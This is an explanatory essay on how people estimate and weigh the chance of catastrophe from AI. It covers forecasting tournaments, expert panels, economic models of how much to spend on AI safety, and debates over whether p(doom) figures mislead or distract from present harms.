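The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried to get better estimates by having people with opposing views argue. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, answered dozens of shorter-term questions, and tried to change one another's minds.

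The tournament's organizers could not reward correct forecasts about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that they instead offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' answers. If careful people tend to get closer to the truth, predicting their answers is a reasonable substitute for predicting the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works where there is little evidence to find. They add that participants in a future tournament might simply start from the published medians and adjust them slightly.

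The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, meaning the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the median chance of extinction was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Four months of argument barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried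 the other participants were.

Some participants blamed the format, in which they argued through written comments with a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates. One said that replies often took more than a week, long enough to forget the details. The experts and superforecasters differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate may partly reflect which experts were willing to spend months discussing human extinction.

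In 2023 Forecasting Research Institute researchers then brought together a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for the source of their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Much of the gap came from general views about how the world works, which no single fact about AI was likely to change.

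### How the tournament's forecasters have done so far

Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
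|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Actual score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, since a model that improves at one kind of test usually improves at others, so the true ratio is probably much closer to the 2 or 4 to 1 that each result gives. The results are still evidence that the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, which weakens their low estimates of extinction to the extent that those depended on slow progress. A forecaster could have answered 0.38% by expecting either weak AI or powerful but harmless AI.

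The experts were not consistently better than the superforecasters at predicting new technology. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all participants, accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk. A government that wanted to listen only to the forecasters with the best records would therefore learn almost nothing from this tournament about whether to believe those who gave higher estimates of risk.

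More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

### The 2026 panel

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a round from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Insider.gr, a Greek news site, reported the main results from a Bloomberg article. The last row of the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

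| Outcome | By the end of | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |
| An AI event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% | 70% |

None of these is an estimate of extinction, which must be less likely than the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The experts' 2% by 2050 is already far below Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that everyone will die within ten years. A politician who had heard only Hubinger's number would have a poor idea of what a typical expert on this panel believes.

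The superforecasters thought a smaller disaster was more likely than the experts did, and a huge one less likely. So they don't seem to think AI is safe, but they doubt that an accident would grow into a catastrophe, and some forecasters expected early disasters to prompt governments to step in. The public gave the smaller disaster only a 35% chance.

If AI progress is slow and AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, the panel's median expert gives a 2% chance of the catastrophe by 2100. The estimate rises to 10% if progress is rapid and AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The optimists and the pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

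This is more useful to a government than a single p(doom), because governments can influence how fast AI develops. But slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths. Progress might be slow because the technology is harder than people expect, and AI might then be safer for reasons that a law couldn't reproduce.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, compared this work to tracking inflation expectations. Economists have regularly surveyed professional forecasters since the 1960s, and the US Federal Reserve follows the results. The comparison supports asking the same questions every year to see when opinion changes. But it doesn't make the answers about extinction any more reliable, because they can't be checked against results each year as inflation forecasts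 can.

Some of the panel's other forecasts can be checked in the same way. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend heavily on the question's wording. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

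### AI forecasters

In Tetlock's Automatic AI Risks Outlook project, AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at under 5%. Harford adds that they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by then at 8.5%. He thinks the smaller disasters the project covers may teach people something about the larger ones.

These AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But governments need to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. Scott Alexander discussed this for Astral Codex Ten with researchers from Karger's institute, who had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions, apparently because the systems didn't fully understand what the questions meant. The researchers now test the systems on Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game,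 change one thing and see what difference it makes.

Nobody can rerun events to test a forecast about AI policy. AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI progress, as people do. When Alexander asked whether one could tell an AI forecaster to assume fast progress, the researchers said that it just raises all its AI-related numbers without working out the consequences. For now, the Outlook's 5% estimate is another opinion, though it is easy to update.

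### Small probabilities and large budgets

Economists use p(doom) to estimate how much spending to reduce AI risk would be justified. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with the response to COVID. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade at least that high.

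If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that would be about 5% of GDP a year. Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he tried, even if future generations are given no weight.

The benefit to each person is the reduction in risk multiplied by $10 million:

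| Risk without the spending | Value per person of halving it |
|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 |
| 0.01% | $500 |

Even the last row comes to about $170 billion for the whole US population, so a person can think an AI catastrophe very unlikely and still want the government to spend heavily to prevent it. But the table assumes the spending halves the risk. If it lowers a 0.01% risk by only one part in a thousand, the benefit per person falls from $500 to $1. Jones says the right amount depends on how effective the spending is, and people know even less about that than about p(doom).

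One argument holds that extinction would mean losing every life that might ever exist, so almost any probability of it outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Shulman and Thornley are also wary of it, writing that a democratic government can't adopt an argument that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. But they find that the kind of cost-benefit analysis governments use for road safety already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

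That answers the comparison with Pascal but not the complaint about the inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that even a 1% risk of billions of deaths would justify drastic measures, which is why they object to using a figure that has no method behind it. Anybody can assert a 0.01% chance of some disaster, and a government can't spend $170 billion on each one. It needs evidence about AI to justify taking AI more seriously than an alien invasion.

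Economists also ask how much risk is worth accepting for AI's benefits. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, describes a model by Jones in which AI makes people much richer but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The answer depends on how much happier extra wealth makes people. One common assumption, logarithmic utility, is that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.

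A simplified version shows what follows. Say that life at today's standard is worth 6 units, death is worth 0, and consumption grows by 10% a year while the AI runs. If people switch the AI off after T years, their expected well-being is

(6 + 0.1T) × e^(−0.01T).

This is highest at T = 40, when consumption has grown about 55-fold and the chance that everyone has died is 33%. People with these preferences would accept that risk of extinction in exchange for that much growth in consumption.

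Now suppose that extra wealth adds less and less to well-being, which can never exceed 7 units. In the formula, 7 − e^(−0.1T) replaces 6 + 0.1T. It is then best to stop after about four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%. Jones finds that people who are even more averse to risk should accept 2% or less. Two people who agree on p(doom) can therefore disagree completely about whether to build the technology if they value wealth differently.

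*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares futures in which AI takes over the economy. In the best of them, AI shares human goals and makes everyone rich. In others it kills everyone, either at once or later. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner who cared about human welfare would pay a lot to avoid the bad outcomes, even if they were unlikely. If the risk couldn't be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to build such AI at all. That last result reverses only if well-being can grow without limit, as in Jones's logarithmic case, and even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount to reduce the risk.

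They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their results held for a wide range of assumptions, so the conclusion doesn't need a precise p(doom), though it does assume that p(doom) isn't practically zero and that research makes AI safer.

### Do the figures lend false authority?

In September 2026 several writers complained that Hubinger's percentage made a guess sound like a measurement. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign." Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people who hear "10%" from the head of a company's alignment science team assume he has evidence and relevant expertise. People estimating the risk of extinction from AI have no past cases to study, unlike epidemiologists during COVID, who had earlier outbreaks. Gold added that Hubinger had graduated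 from college only in 2019.

An estimate from Samotsvety (2024), a group of skilled forecasters, shows how exact a guess can look. The group put the chance of an AI calamity within a decade at 9.7%, meaning an event that might lead to an existential catastrophe, not extinction itself. Six forecasters had answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and the 9.7% comes from taking the geometric mean of their odds. The median of the same answers is 13%, and the ordinary average is 17.3%. Samotsvety published the individual answers and some of the reasoning, but anyone who quotes only the 9.7% hides how widely the forecasters disagreed and how much the result depends on the averaging method.

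Careful critics make mistakes with these numbers too. Shendruk's article gives Hubinger's estimate as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, but his estimate was for the next decade.

She also claims that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. The tournament's results contradict this for short-term questions, where a sample of the educated public scored far below the typical participant, at about the level of the worst 3%. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, which is a good reason not to put too much trust in any of their forecasts. On extinction she may well be right, since nobody has a track record of predicting it.

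Experts' warnings would still carry authority if they left out the numbers. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to warn people in words. If Hubinger had said only that AI could kill everyone, the public would still have heard it from a senior researcher at Anthropic, but wouldn't have known whether he meant one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical request, that forecasters publish how they reached a figure and what evidence they used. They praise the tournament for doing this, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only an average.

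Harford doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They may have got the total right, but they hadn't considered whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a government with an accurate p(doom) could still prepare for the wrong disaster.

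### Do they distract from present harms?

Shendruk also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing, and that this suits the companies responsible. She cites the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 1,600 reports of harm or near harm, with the monthly count rising. In one case, scammers used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. The database shows that many harms already need attention, but not that they would get more of it if nobody mentioned extinction.

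Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three experiments published in 2025, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some described its present effects on society, and some described its benefits. People who read the catastrophe headlines became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

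This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, in which readers have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. However, the experiments measured what people said just after reading a few headlines. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects in both without making any individual care less about them. The experiments also did not test Harford's version, in which worrying about AI makes people forget about nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.
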